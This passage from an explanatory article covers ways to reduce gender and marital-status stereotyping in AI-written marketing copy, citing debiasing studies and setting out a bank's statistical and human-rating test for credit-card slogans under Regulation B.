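A company can also train a model on examples that weaken the association. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers copy the training sentences and swap the gendered words, so that "she compared interest rates" appears as often as "he compared interest rates". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that they did much better when the answer fitted a stereotype about jobs. Swapped training data, combined with adjusted word embeddings, removed this gap without a significant loss of accuracy on the usual tests.

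That task has a correct answer, so success is easy to define. Results for general language models were less encouraging. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) compared five methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* and found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling. A model may get a better bias score because it has become worse at predicting text in general, and still have the association.

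Training can also hide an association from one test but not from another. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender bias. The embeddings scored better on the standard measure of bias, but a classifier could still tell whether a word had originally leaned male or female, with 89% accuracy for one adjustment method and 97% for another. If a company trains a model to avoid "beautiful" and "empower", the model might rely on "elegant" and "confidence" in slogans for women instead.

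All three studies used models from before ChatGPT. Training on ordinary shop data doesn't solve the problem, because eBay's own model was trained that way and still wrote different copy for men's and women's versions of the same product. Retraining makes most sense for a company that runs its own model and produces a lot of copy. Other companies will usually find it cheaper to change the prompt.

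### A check that a firm could run

The bank with the credit card could test its slogans before using them. It would write ten differently worded prompts that all give the same facts about the card, then run each one for "married women", "divorced women", "women" and no stated audience, changing only the audience. Comparing the slogans for married and divorced women isolates the effect of marital status. Comparing both with the other two versions shows which group the model treats differently.

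The number of slogans depends on the smallest difference the bank cares about. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of slogans in two groups that mention the interest rate, the number needed for each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 30% and 20% at the usual significance threshold, the bank needs about 290 slogans per group, so 30 from each of the ten prompts would be enough. If the shares are 30% and 25%, it needs about 1,250 per group.

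The formula treats the slogans as independent, but slogans from the same prompt may resemble each other, so the bank should also look at each prompt separately. If there were no real difference, nine or more of the ten prompts would differ in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

The bank should first count how often each group's slogans give the rate, the fee, the limit and the rewards, because missing facts can affect a reader's choice. It should then mask audience labels such as "divorced" and "wife", so that a slogan doesn't score as stereotyped just for naming its audience. After that, it can count a few themes chosen in advance. A classifier trained to predict a slogan's audience, using the masked slogans from seven prompts and tested on those from the other three, can reveal differences that nobody thought to count. If it does little better than chance, it has found no pattern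 that carries over to new prompts.

The bank also needs a human baseline of first drafts that copywriters write from the same facts without AI. Whoever scores the slogans shouldn't know which ones came from a model. A few dozen human slogans per group will show only large differences.

Married and divorced women should then rate a mixture of the slogans without knowing who wrote them or for whom. The bank can ask how relevant each slogan is and whether it puts them off. It should also ask whether they think the bank would refuse them or offer them worse terms because of their marital status. This question is close to the test in Regulation B. If none of 100 divorced women thinks so, the true share among divorced women is probably below 3%. The bank could also ask the women to choose between two cards, to see whether the tailored slogan leads more of them to choose the expensive one.

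Test results may be legally sensitive. To encourage lenders to find and correct problems, Regulation B prevents government agencies and applicants from using the results of some voluntary self-tests in legal proceedings. In April 2026 the CFPB deleted the words that extended this protection to claims by prospective applicants. It said it intended no substantive change, but state attorneys general warned that lenders might now test less. A US lender should get legal advice before it starts testing.

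Before looking at the results, the bank should decide what would make it change the copy. It might keep a tailored line only if the intended readers find it more relevant than the general one, few of them dislike it, and every group gets the same facts. If a line fails, the bank can try one of the remedies and repeat the test. The second test should include the relevance ratings, because removing the stereotype may also remove the reason for tailoring the line. The bank should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.
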